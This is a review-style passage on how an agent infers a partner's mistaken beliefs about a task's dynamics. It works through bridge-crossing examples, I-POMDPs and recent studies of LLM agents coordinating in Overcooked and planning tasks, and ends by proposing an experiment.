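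Participants solved an average of 12.4 equations before the lesson and 16.6 after it, but targeted lessons did not produce reliably more improvement than random ones. Every participant received a lesson, so the study cannot separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of practice. It also cannot show whether targeting failed because the diagnoses were inaccurate or because the lessons made too little use of them.

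Students' existing skills are part of the explanation. If mastery is defined as a proficiency of 0.85, 35 per cent of participants had mastered every skill, so there was little left to target. Another 14 per cent had mastered none, so any lesson would have addressed a weakness. The remaining half had mastered some skills but not others. In this group, students given targeted lessons solved 5.3 more equations than before, compared with 3.0 more for those given random lessons (p < 0.05).

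This result is promising but fragile. The researchers looked at this group after finding no difference overall, and when they set mastery at 0.9 instead, the gains were 4.2 and 2.7 and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.07). They suggest using the learner's uncertainty in future, so that a student practises a skill only when the learner infers with high confidence that the student lacks it.

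### When a correction is worth making

A lesson takes up a student's time, and a warning can distract a driver, so the learner has to decide whether a correction would help enough to justify the time or distraction. In the bridge example, suppose the learner knows the real slip probability is 0.1 and sees the traveller taking the road. If the traveller believes the probability is 0.5, a correction would lead it to take the bridge, which is worth 8 instead of 6. But the traveller may already believe 0.1 and take the road because it doesn't mind the extra distance, in which case the correction would change nothing.

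Let q be the probability that the traveller holds the false belief. Ignoring choice noise, the message adds an expected 2q points on the next trip. If sending it deducts 0.5 points, it raises the expected score overall only when q is above 0.25.

Choice noise raises this threshold. With a precision of 1, the misinformed traveller already takes the bridge on 12 per cent of trips and would still take the road on 12 per cent after hearing the truth. The gain falls from 2 points to 1.52, so q has to be above 0.33.

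Future trips lower the threshold for q by much more. The traveller needs to hear the message only once, so if it has ten trips ahead and chooses without noise, the gain is 20q and the message is worth sending when q is above 0.025. A learner that expects to deal with a partner for a long time should usually speak up, even if it doubts that anything is wrong, unless too many needless corrections would make the partner stop listening.

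Watching first can help when the decision is close. Suppose only one trip for the prize of 10 remains and the learner puts q at 0.2, too low to justify the message. Watching a trip for a prize of 2 would help the learner tell which kind of traveller this is, while more trips for the prize of 10 would not. If the traveller takes the bridge on the trip for 2, q rises to 0.49 and the learner should send the message. If it takes the road, q falls to 0.04.

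Tutors also have to choose between assessing a student and teaching, since assessment takes time from teaching but can lead to a better choice of what to teach next. *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design* treats tutoring as a partially observable decision process in which the student's knowledge is the hidden state. Its automated tutors taught number concepts faster than the comparison policies. The dissertation also describes a way to predict how much a game will reveal about its players. In a game about learning concepts, the best designs yielded up to twice as much information as an uninformed design.

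The message only needs to correct errors that affect the traveller's choice. The traveller may be wrong about the bridge's height, age and slipperiness, but only the error about slipperiness affects which route they take. The learner doesn't have to give the exact slip probability, since the traveller will prefer the bridge if they accept any figure below 0.3. Researchers in automated planning call this kind of explanation model reconciliation. The system compares its own model with the person's and mentions the differences that make its plan look wrong to that person.

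A message also has to be convincing enough to help. A traveller who trusts the learner only halfway might move its belief from 0.5 to 0.3, where the bridge and the road are equally good, so the message would bring no benefit. Letting the traveller watch a few safe crossings might work better than quoting a number.

Correction and transfer can interfere with each other. Suppose the learner has been turning the grid user's "left" into "up", and then explains the controls. The user now presses "up" to move up, but the learner still translates the press according to the user's old belief and sends the user somewhere else. After a successful correction, the learner has to infer the partner's beliefs again or switch the assistance off.

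### When the partner may be right

A correction is helpful only if the learner knows better than the partner. Suppose the learner is unsure about the bridge itself, and thinks the real slip probability is 0.5 with probability 0.2 and 0.1 with probability 0.8. The traveller may be informed and believe the true value, or uninformed and believe 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. The learner knows the traveller's reward, including the 4 points it loses by taking the road.

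Now the traveller takes the road. If the learner thinks that the traveller is informed with probability 0.8, the probability of this choice is

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80 if the bridge is really dangerous

0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20 if it is not

The 0.5 is the chance that an uninformed traveller takes the road, averaged over its two possible beliefs. Bayes' rule then gives

P(dangerous | road) = (0.2 × 0.80) / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.20) = 0.51

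with unrounded figures. If the traveller is informed with probability only 0.2, the same choice raises the probability from 0.2 to just 0.25.

Observing more trips by the same traveller shows more clearly what it believes, but not whether it has good reasons for that belief.

| What the learner sees | P(dangerous) if a traveller is informed with probability 0.8 | If with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
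| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One road choice | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Two road choices by one traveller | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| So many that the traveller certainly believes 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| One road choice by each of two travellers | 0.81 | 0.32 |

Two travellers who each take the road once give better evidence than one who takes it every day, as long as they formed their beliefs independently. If both heard the same rumour, the second adds almost no evidence.

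Seeing the traveller choose the road also makes the learner less sure that the traveller is informed. That probability falls from 0.8 to 0.68 because the learner initially thought the bridge was probably safe. A learner that could revise only its belief about the bridge or only its belief about the traveller would explain the choice entirely through that belief, and would either trust the traveller too much or dismiss it too quickly.

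These figures determine whether the learner should correct the traveller. Suppose the traveller believes the slip probability is 0.5 and the learner persuades it that the probability is 0.1. The traveller then gains 2 points per trip if the learner is right and loses 2 if the learner is wrong. Once the traveller's belief is clear, the correction gains an expected 0.91 points if the probability that the traveller was informed is 0.2, but loses an expected 0.77 if that probability is 0.8. In the second case, the learner should keep quiet and take the road itself.

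The learner can estimate how well informed a partner is by asking it questions the learner already knows the answers to. Suppose the learner thinks a partner has a 0.2 probability of being informed, then finds that the partner has correct beliefs about three other bridges. An uninformed partner would be right about all three only one time in eight, so its probability of being informed rises to 0.67. This assumes that a partner who is informed about one bridge is informed about all of them.

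*Learning from others* gives a general Bayesian account of this kind of learning. It notes that most models of learning treat data as randomly collected facts about the world, although much of what people learn comes from watching others act for their own reasons. The onlooker at the plant nursery learned this way, but assumed the coworker was certainly right.

Wei and colleagues let the user of their method decide how far to make that assumption by setting a weight λ, which determines how accurate the learner takes the expert's model to be. This weight plays a role similar to the probability that the traveller is informed, but the user chooses it in advance and the learner never revises it after seeing what the expert does. Another difference is that a high λ ties the expert's supposed beliefs to the records, so the learner can learn about the environment from the expert's choices mainly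 where records are scarce.

They also show why accurate dynamics matter to a learner that wants to perform as well as the expert. In the real environment, the gap between the two is at most

ε_π / (1 − γ) + γ (C + 1) R_max √(2ε_B) / (1 − γ)²

where ε_π measures how badly the learner's policy predicts the expert's actions, and ε_B measures how far the fitted dynamics are from the real ones in the situations the expert visits. R_max limits the size of the rewards, and C limits how differently the learner and the expert spend their time. With γ at 0.99, the first error counts 100 times, while the second term has a factor of 9,900 before C and R_max enter. A small mistake in the dynamics can therefore cost a great deal over a long task. Wei and colleagues conclude that earlier methods of joint estimation, which did nothing to make the dynamics accurate, would generally perform poorly.

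Trusting the expert did not always help. In one of Wei and colleagues' nine tests, a simulated cheetah had to learn to run using records that covered little of the expert's behavior. A rival method did significantly better. It first fitted the dynamics to the records and then inferred the reward, with a penalty for entering unfamiliar situations. Wei and colleagues think their own method's pessimism made it too cautious there.

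### Deciding whom to watch

Watching a partner takes time that the learner could use to try things out. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines how people choose between the two. Participants moved a figure around a small grid to reach a treasure chest. A coloured barrier could block the way, and to pass it they needed an amulet that only one of several wizards had. On each turn they could move one step, which used 3 points, or watch another figure take one step, which used 1. Asking a wizard used 5. Leftover points counted towards a bonus.

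The computer controlled the other figures. Most were experts that knew which wizard had the amulet, and each took the best route to its own chest, but participants didn't always know which chest that was. So a figure that walked past a wizard might have known that this wizard had nothing, or might have been heading for a chest that needed no amulet.

Ying and colleagues' model compares the cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching figure j:

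Q_j = Σ pᵢ × (c × Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

Each i is a hypothesis about what the figure wants and believes, and pᵢ is its probability according to inverse planning. Tᵢ is the number of further steps before the figure's route would show which wizard has the amulet, c is the cost of watching one step, and Cᵢ is the cost of the participant's own journey after that. The model watches the figure with the lowest Q_j if that is lower than the cost of acting now.

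Suppose two wizards are equally likely to be the right one, and trying the wrong one first wastes four steps and one question, for a total loss of 17 points. Acting at once then loses 8.5 points on average. Watching the expert first is worthwhile if the expert will reveal the answer within three steps, but not if that will take ten.

Ying and colleagues ran four experiments with 321 participants, of whom they kept 298. They fixed all the model's settings in advance, and its predictions of how long people would watch had correlations of between 0.90 and 0.95 with what people did. On a stricter measure that also penalises differences in the absolute amount of watching, the model scored 0.89 over all four experiments. Three reduced versions, which left out the inference about the other figure's mind, the weighing of costs, or both, scored no higher than 0.21. The version that inferred goals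 and beliefs but ignored costs watched for too long.

In the fourth experiment, one of the two figures was a novice that didn't know where the amulet was, the other was an expert, and participants knew which was which. When there were few wizards and the novice stood near one of them, participants watched the novice, because its next move after visiting that wizard showed whether it had got the amulet. When there were many wizards, the novice's next move ruled out only a few possibilities, and participants watched the expert instead.

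The bridge example also shows that a partner's expertise is valuable only when it could change what the learner does. The learner initially gives a 0.2 probability that the bridge is dangerous, so it would take the bridge. Knowing the truth would save it 2 points with probability 0.2, or 0.4 points per trip on average. Watching a traveller until the traveller's belief is clear saves half as much if the traveller is informed with probability 0.8. It saves nothing if that probability is 0.2, because the learner would take the bridge whatever the traveller did.

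In all four experiments, people watched more than the model predicted, and they often made occasional checks on the figure that the model ignored. Ying and colleagues suggest that participants may have been curious, or unsure of their interpretation of the other figures.

Participants in this game learned where an amulet was, a fact about the current state that is easier to determine by watching than a slip probability. The experts were also never wrong, and participants knew who the experts were.

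## Joint tasks with a partner who plans on different dynamics

When two agents work on one task, what an action achieves depends on what the other agent does. If a cook puts a finished soup on the counter, the customer gets it only if a colleague carries it over. The partner's model of the environment therefore has to include some model of the learner, and the partner can be wrong about the environment, the learner, or both.

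### Waiting at the wrong place

Suppose the traveller now carries a parcel that the learner must help unload on the far side. The team earns 10 points if the traveller gets across and finds the learner there, and nothing otherwise. The bridge and the road end in different places, so the learner can wait at only one of them. As before, taking the bridge deducts 1 point, taking the road deducts 4, the real slip probability is 0.1 and the choice precision is 1. For now, the traveller assumes the learner will be in the right place, so it values the two routes as it did when it travelled alone.

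A learner that assumes shared dynamics thinks the traveller also believes the probability is 0.1. It expects the traveller to take the bridge with probability 0.88, and waits there. If the traveller really believes the probability is 0.5, it takes the road with probability 0.88. Waiting at the bridge then earns an average of 0.12 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.1 points per trip, while waiting at the end of the road would have earned 8.8. The wrong assumption therefore lowers the team's score by 7.7 points per trip. The traveller's own mistake lowers it much less, because a trip by road is 2 points worse than a trip by bridge if the learner is in the right place.

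A more careful learner treats the partner as one of several types, each with its own believed dynamics. To predict the next trip, it calculates how likely each type is to take each route and averages these probabilities, weighted by the current probability of each type. It then waits where it expects to earn more. After each trip, it updates the probabilities of the types by Bayes' rule. The table shows a learner that starts with a probability of 0.1 that the traveller believes 0.5, and then sees the traveller take the road.

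| Road trips seen | P(traveller believes 0.5) | P(next trip is by road) | Expected points, waiting at the bridge | Waiting at the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 2.0 | 7.7 |

This learner waits in the wrong place twice before moving. After one road trip, it still slightly prefers the bridge because an informed traveller might have taken the road by chance.

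A learner that assumes shared dynamics but can revise its view of the traveller's reward will also move to the road. It will infer that the traveller doesn't mind the longer way, and this explanation predicts the trips just as well until the prize changes. If the prize falls to 2, the learner stays at the road while the traveller usually switches to the bridge, and the learner's choice of place earns 0.2 points instead of 1.6. So if a joint task never changes, the learner may not need the right explanation of its partner's actions.

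### The general form

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) presents the general version of this procedure, called an interactive partially observable Markov decision process. The agent keeps probabilities over pairs of a state and a model of the other agent, rather than over states alone.

The most detailed models are types. A type, θ, lists everything that determines what a rational agent would do: its state estimate, its possible actions and observations, the dynamics it plans with, how it thinks observations arise, its reward, and how it weighs the future. Two partners who differ only in their believed dynamics are therefore two different types. After taking action a_l and observing o, the learner revises its probabilities as follows:

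P′(s′, θ′) ∝ Σ P(s, θ) × P(a_p | θ) × T(s′ | s, a_l, a_p) × O(o | s′, a_l, a_p) × P(θ′ | θ, s′, a_l, a_p)

The sum runs over the earlier states, the earlier types and the partner's possible actions, a_p. The learner does not need to see those actions, since it can infer them from their effects. T is the learner's own model of the two actions' combined effect. The partner's believed dynamics help determine which action the type takes, and they determine how the partner's state estimate changes afterwards, which is the last factor. The rest of the type stays fixed, so representing a partner that learns about the bridge requires a richer model in which slipperiness is part of the hidden state.

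Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give equal probability to all of a type's best actions and none to the others. One careless action by the partner would then rule out its true type, so soft-optimal choice is safer here too.

Their example is a two-player game with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a prize worth 10 is behind the other. A player who opens the tiger's door loses 100. A player may instead listen, which loses 1, and hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Whenever either player opens a door, the game places the tiger again at random. A player can also hear a creak when the other opens a door.

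Suppose both players start out knowing nothing and both listen, and the learner hears a growl from the left. It now thinks the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. The partner also heard a growl, from the correct side with probability 0.85, so the learner can work out that the partner heard it on the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and then predict what the partner will do next. In a three-step game, a learner that began with no idea of the partner's beliefs predicts that the partner will listen at the second step with probability 0.97. A learner that treats the partner as random noise would keep this probability fixed at 0.8 and earn less on average.

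The framework allows for partners with different dynamics, but both players in this game plan on the same dynamics. The learner knows everything about its partner except where the partner thinks the tiger is, so it infers only a belief about the state.

### The cost of nested beliefs

The partner's type may itself contain a model of the learner, which may contain a model of the partner, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi end this nesting at a chosen level. An agent at level 0 doesn't model the other agent and treats its actions as noise in the environment. An agent at level 1 thinks the other is at level 0, and each further level adds one more layer of modeling.

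If the learner considers M models at each level, reasoning at level l means solving on the order of M^l planning problems. With ten possible state estimates, level 1 takes about ten planning problems and level 3 about a thousand. If the learner also allows for ten possible slip probabilities, M rises to 100 and level 3 takes about a million. Each planning problem is itself hard. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve every case when the number of steps is fixed, and no algorithm of any kind can when the number of steps is unlimited.

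However many levels of nested beliefs an agent models, it can fail to predict another agent that reasons more deeply. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed to track nested beliefs by replacing the full set with a random sample, which they update at every level. Their method does not reduce the number of plans that the learner has to compare, which grows quickly with the number of steps ahead.

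### Wrong about the bridge or wrong about the learner

The traveller has so far assumed that the learner would be in the right place. Now let w be the probability it gives to finding the learner at the bridge, and p its believed slip probability. The bridge is worth 10w(1 − p) − 1 to the traveller and the road 10(1 − w) − 4, so the road is worth

7 − 10w(2 − p)

more than the bridge. The traveller's choices therefore depend only on the product w(2 − p). A traveller who believes the slip probability is 0.5 and expects the learner at the bridge with probability 0.4 takes the road 73 per cent of the time. So does a traveller who correctly believes 0.1 and expects the learner there with probability 0.32. However many trips the learner watches, it can't tell whether the traveller distrusts the bridge or expects to find nobody at the end of it.

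If a helper were posted at each end, the traveller's expectations about the learner would no longer matter. Each kind of traveller would choose as it would alone, so the learner could tell them apart. In general, the learner can look for a version of the task in which its own behaviour makes no difference to the partner.

The learner can also coordinate without finding out which kind of traveller it is working with. If it announces that it will wait at the bridge and the traveller believes it, the traveller can earn nothing by taking the road, so both kinds will almost certainly take the bridge. The team then earns about 8 points per trip, but the learner gives up the chance to learn about p, because almost any traveller would make the same choice.

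Repeated misses make the confusion worse. Suppose the traveller has taken the road twice and found the learner at the bridge both times. The traveller now expects the learner at the bridge with probability 0.8, and will take the bridge 99 per cent of the time even if it still believes the slip probability is 0.5. But the learner has seen two road trips and moved to the road. The two miss each other again, and a learner that can revise only its estimate of p will conclude that the traveller no longer thinks the bridge is dangerous.

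*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports similar failures among language-model agents in repeated coordination games. When both agents reasoned about how the other would respond to the last failure, each expected the other to switch, so neither did and they failed again. Other badly matched pairs often switched together and kept alternating between the same two options. These failures came from wrong predictions about the partner, not from disagreement about the rules of the games.

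*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) isolates this second kind of error with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, and Bob has to guess the number from her action. Each pair that trains together settles on its own code, and 24 possible codes give every number a different action. When an Alice from one pair plays with a Bob from another, they know the rules equally well but still fail because they learned different codes.

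The distinction is even harder to draw when the partner is at level 0, because it has no separate model of the learner that could be wrong. In the tiger game, a level 0 agent allows for the other player by assuming that each door opens by itself with probability 0.1 per turn. It therefore plans as though the tiger might move while the agent is listening. After two growls from the left, it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the tiger being there, compared with 0.97 for an agent that knew it was alone. This lowers the expected gain from opening the right-hand door from 6.7 to 4.8 points. A learner who forgot that the agent was allowing for another player would infer that the agent had a false belief about how the tiger moves.

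The learner can make the same mistake in its own model. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) points out that when an agent treats its teammates as noise, the environment seems to change whenever a teammate changes its policy. The paper's proposed model keeps separate sets of internal variables for the environment and the teammate. This suggests that the learner can check whether a supposed fact about the bridge changes when a different partner joins. If it does, it was probably a fact about the partner.

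Agents that can talk may compare their views directly. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a planner sets sub-goals and an actor carries them out, and the two can fail because they interpret the state of the task differently. Having both state their interpretations and resolve the differences improved coordination, and neither needed to know the true state. They can still agree on something false, such as that the bridge fails half the time, and coordinate smoothly on taking the road instead.

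### Separate models of self and other

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built agents that separate their own beliefs from those they attribute to a partner. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses actions both to reach outcomes it prefers and to gain information. The focal agent holds four sets of beliefs: its beliefs about its own situation, the world, the partner's situation, and what the partner believes about the world. It plans by alternating between the two agents. It predicts what the partner would probably do, works out what it should do in response, and predicts what each of them would observe.

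In one task, two agents on a 3 by 3 grid had to swap corners. The shortest route for both ran through the central cell, but if they met there, they were permanently stuck. Without the partner model, each agent assumed that the other was equally likely to make any valid move, and both went to the centre and got stuck. When one agent had the partner model, it predicted that the other would go through the centre, so it went around that cell.

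In the other task, both agents knew of one apple. Without the partner model, both went for it and one got nothing. With the model, the focal agent left that apple to its partner, searched elsewhere and found another. It was partly lucky to find one, since apples appeared at random.

Pitliya and colleagues gave the focal agent its partner's goals and a fixed model of how the partner thinks, including the dynamics it plans with. The agent inferred only the partner's likely moves and beliefs about the state. Their framework allows the two agents to have different models of the environment. They report only single illustrative runs and leave statistical comparison and learning a partner's model to future work.

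Other systems use the learner's own model of the environment to simulate the partner. In *MetaMind*, Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) train an agent to infer its own goals and beliefs from its actions, and then to apply the same inference to others. The agent predicts what another agent will believe next by using the dynamics it has learned for itself. Wang and colleagues report a win rate 54 per cent higher than that of earlier decentralised methods in a simulated combat game, where the same rules apply to everyone. With the mistaken traveller, the method would face the same problem as the learner at the wrong end of the bridge, because it would simulate the traveller using the learner's belief about how safe the bridge is.

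### Acting on what the learner knows about a teammate

Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and divide up the fetching, cooking and serving. A common failure is that both do the same job. In August 2026, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues tested whether knowing what a teammate is doing is enough to prevent this (*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*).

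Their agent watches the partner's movements and uses inverse planning to infer which skill the partner is carrying out, from a fixed list that includes chopping and washing. A language model uses the result to choose the agent's own next skill. The agent normally finishes a skill before choosing another, and stops early only when it was confident in its estimate and the partner does something unlikely under that estimate.

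The comparison agent, ProAgent, also plans with a language model but does not revise its beliefs in this way. In an open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's skill almost equally well, in 79 and 78 per cent of cases, but ProAgent duplicated the partner's job 30 per cent of the time and the new agent only 15 per cent. Goel and colleagues also measured how often an agent with a correct estimate still chose or continued a skill that didn't complement the partner's. They call this the belief-action gap, a term Okcu and colleagues use for a different quantity. The gap was 0.41 for ProAgent and 0.20 for the new agent. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish alone, it was 0.47 for ProAgent and 0.42 for the new agent, so the method helped much less there.

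A further experiment separated two uses of the inferred skill, deciding when the agent should interrupt itself and informing the language model. With partners who preferred plating and washing in the open kitchen, the full agent averaged 1,533 points. It averaged 1,405 when it could interrupt itself but the language model was not given the inferred skill, and 1,190 when the language model was given the skill but the agent could not interrupt itself. Standard deviations between runs were above 400, and the order was different in a few settings. Still, the pattern suggests that the inference helped mostly by triggering the agent to think again at the right times.

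Agents that replanned at fixed intervals, after certain events, or on the advice of another language model scored about the same as the new agent with these partners, but they replanned between 43 and 169 times per game, compared with twice for the new agent. Agents trained by trial and error in Overcooked were still stronger overall, and the better of two such agents outscored the new one in seven of nine settings.

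The new agent cannot see how the partner carries out a skill, so the inference also assumes that the partner would do it as the agent itself would. If a partner took a longer route because it wrongly believed that a passage was blocked, the agent could not represent that belief and might conclude that the partner was doing a different job.

In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) train a language model to infer something broader than a skill, a numerical summary of its partner's reasoning. The partner's actual reasoning serves as the correct answer during training. In Overcooked, the average score over three kitchens rose from 94.7 before training to 106.7. An agent that was given the partner's real intention and next action scored 117.7, so learning to predict the summary produced about half of the gain available from knowing what the partner was about to do. Training used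 two copies of the same model, but the average score also rose by 17.3 points with a much stronger partner, GPT-5.4. A summary of reasoning could reflect a false belief about dynamics, but it mixes that belief with everything else the partner is thinking, and in these experiments the kitchen worked the same way for both agents.

### From beliefs to plans to finished tasks

In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (October 2026), Yin, Guo and colleagues tested six language models on separate parts of the same problem: working out who had seen what, what each person therefore believed, what plan was best given those beliefs, and whether the team completed the task.

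One of their examples shows what it means to plan under somebody else's beliefs. Three people all know that they are free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. B then learns that she can't make 14:00 and tells only A, and C learns that he can't make 15:00 and also tells only A. If each is asked for the earliest time that seems possible, A should answer 16:00, B 15:00 and C 14:00. Only 16:00 works for everyone, but each answer is correct given what that person knows.

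The full scheduling tasks had five people, five meetings and 16 time slots. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out every person's beliefs correctly in all 455 matched cases, but gave the best plan under those beliefs in only 309 (68 per cent). Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, recovered a complete set of beliefs in only 66 cases but gave the best plan in 227. A plan may depend on only a few of the 80 calendar entries that make up a person's beliefs, so a model can get the plan right while being wrong about most of the other entries.

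The planning scores are also weaker evidence of perspective-taking than they appear. In 96 per cent of a larger set of 485 cases, the best plan given the true calendars was also a best plan given the person's beliefs, so a model could do well by ignoring those beliefs. In the 19 cases where using the person's beliefs gave a strictly better plan, Claude was right 10 times, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got all 19 right.

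In the other set of tasks, one agent had to direct others in finding and moving objects around a simulated house. Yin and colleagues gave the models a correct account of what everyone involved believed, then tested whether a model could name where a given person would look for an object and whether it could complete the whole task.

| Model | Correct place named, given the beliefs (of 218) | Tasks completed without the beliefs (of 40) | Tasks completed with them (of 40) |
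|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 218 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 216 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 218 | 22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 218 | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 218 | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 218 | 38 | 40 |

With access to a person's beliefs, the two smallest models could answer nearly every question about those beliefs, but they still finished few tasks. The 9B model gave no instructions in 35 of its 40 attempts under each condition. The strongest models had little room to improve, and only the 27B model gained much. Yin and colleagues ran each task once and did not test for significance, so differences of one or two tasks mean little.

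They also ran three fixed scripts on 43 household tasks. A script that put the other agent's beliefs first completed 42. One that put the true state of the house first completed only 13, evidently because the other agent didn't share that information. A third script, which first explored to gather the missing information, did nearly as well as the belief-first script, completing 39.

The beliefs in these tasks concern facts, such as where an object is or whether a slot is free. Every agent knows how doors, containers and calendars work. If the gap between recovering beliefs and planning with them is this wide for facts, it may be wider for dynamics, since the planner would have to recompute what the partner expects every action to lead to.

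### How people interpret pairs

People also explain joint actions by weighing physical causes against social ones. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (September 2026), Chen, Thomas and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with a total of 1,554 participants, who read short stories about two people and judged how much the pair wanted something, what physical obstacles they faced, or how close their relationship was.

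In one story, two people bite from the same burrito. They might be intimate, but they might also be very hungry or far from the nearest knife. In the model, physical effort and discomfort count against the reward of each joint action, and a risky action causes less discomfort when the relationship is closer. Participants reasoned in much the same way. They took a shared burrito as weaker evidence of intimacy when a knife was hard to get. When they didn't know where the knife was, the shared bites made them think it was further away.

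Correlations between the model's predictions and average judgements in the different conditions ranged from 0.987 to 0.991. A version without discomfort could not explain how relationships changed people's judgements. With parameters fitted only to the food stories, the model also predicted judgements about sharing a bed, confiding a secret and other situations, with a correlation of 0.977.

In the burrito example, as in the parcel example, the same action can be explained by the environment or by how the two people regard each other. Onlookers seem to weigh the two explanations sensibly. But the pairs were fictional, so the study measures how people interpret others, not whether those interpretations are correct. Chen and colleagues also treat each pair as a single planner with shared knowledge, so their model cannot describe two people who disagree about how far away the knife is, or a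 person who shares reluctantly because they have misjudged what the other expects.

### A test with different dynamics

None of these coordination studies tested whether a learner can infer a partner's false belief about the task's physical dynamics. Their learners infer the partner's intentions, skills, reasoning or beliefs about the current state, and the physical rules are the same for everyone. The evidence that learners can recover the dynamics a partner believes in still comes from studies in which the partner acts alone.

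Overcooked would suit a direct test. Suppose a soup takes 20 steps to cook and the experimenter makes a simulated partner believe it takes 10. The partner will fetch a plate too early and wait at the pot. A learner that infers only skills may correctly label this as plating and leave the plates to the partner, without recognizing that the partner could spend its ten idle steps chopping.

The experimenter could then compare three learners with the same planner: one that assumes the partner knows the cooking time, one that infers what the partner believes, and one that is given the planted belief. The difference between the last two would show how much the team loses when the second learner infers the belief incorrectly. If the third does no better than the first, either the belief doesn't matter in that kitchen or the planner can't use it. The partner would still arrive at the pot ten steps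 early in a kitchen with a different layout, so moving the pair there would help show whether the second learner had inferred the belief or only memorised the partner's habits.
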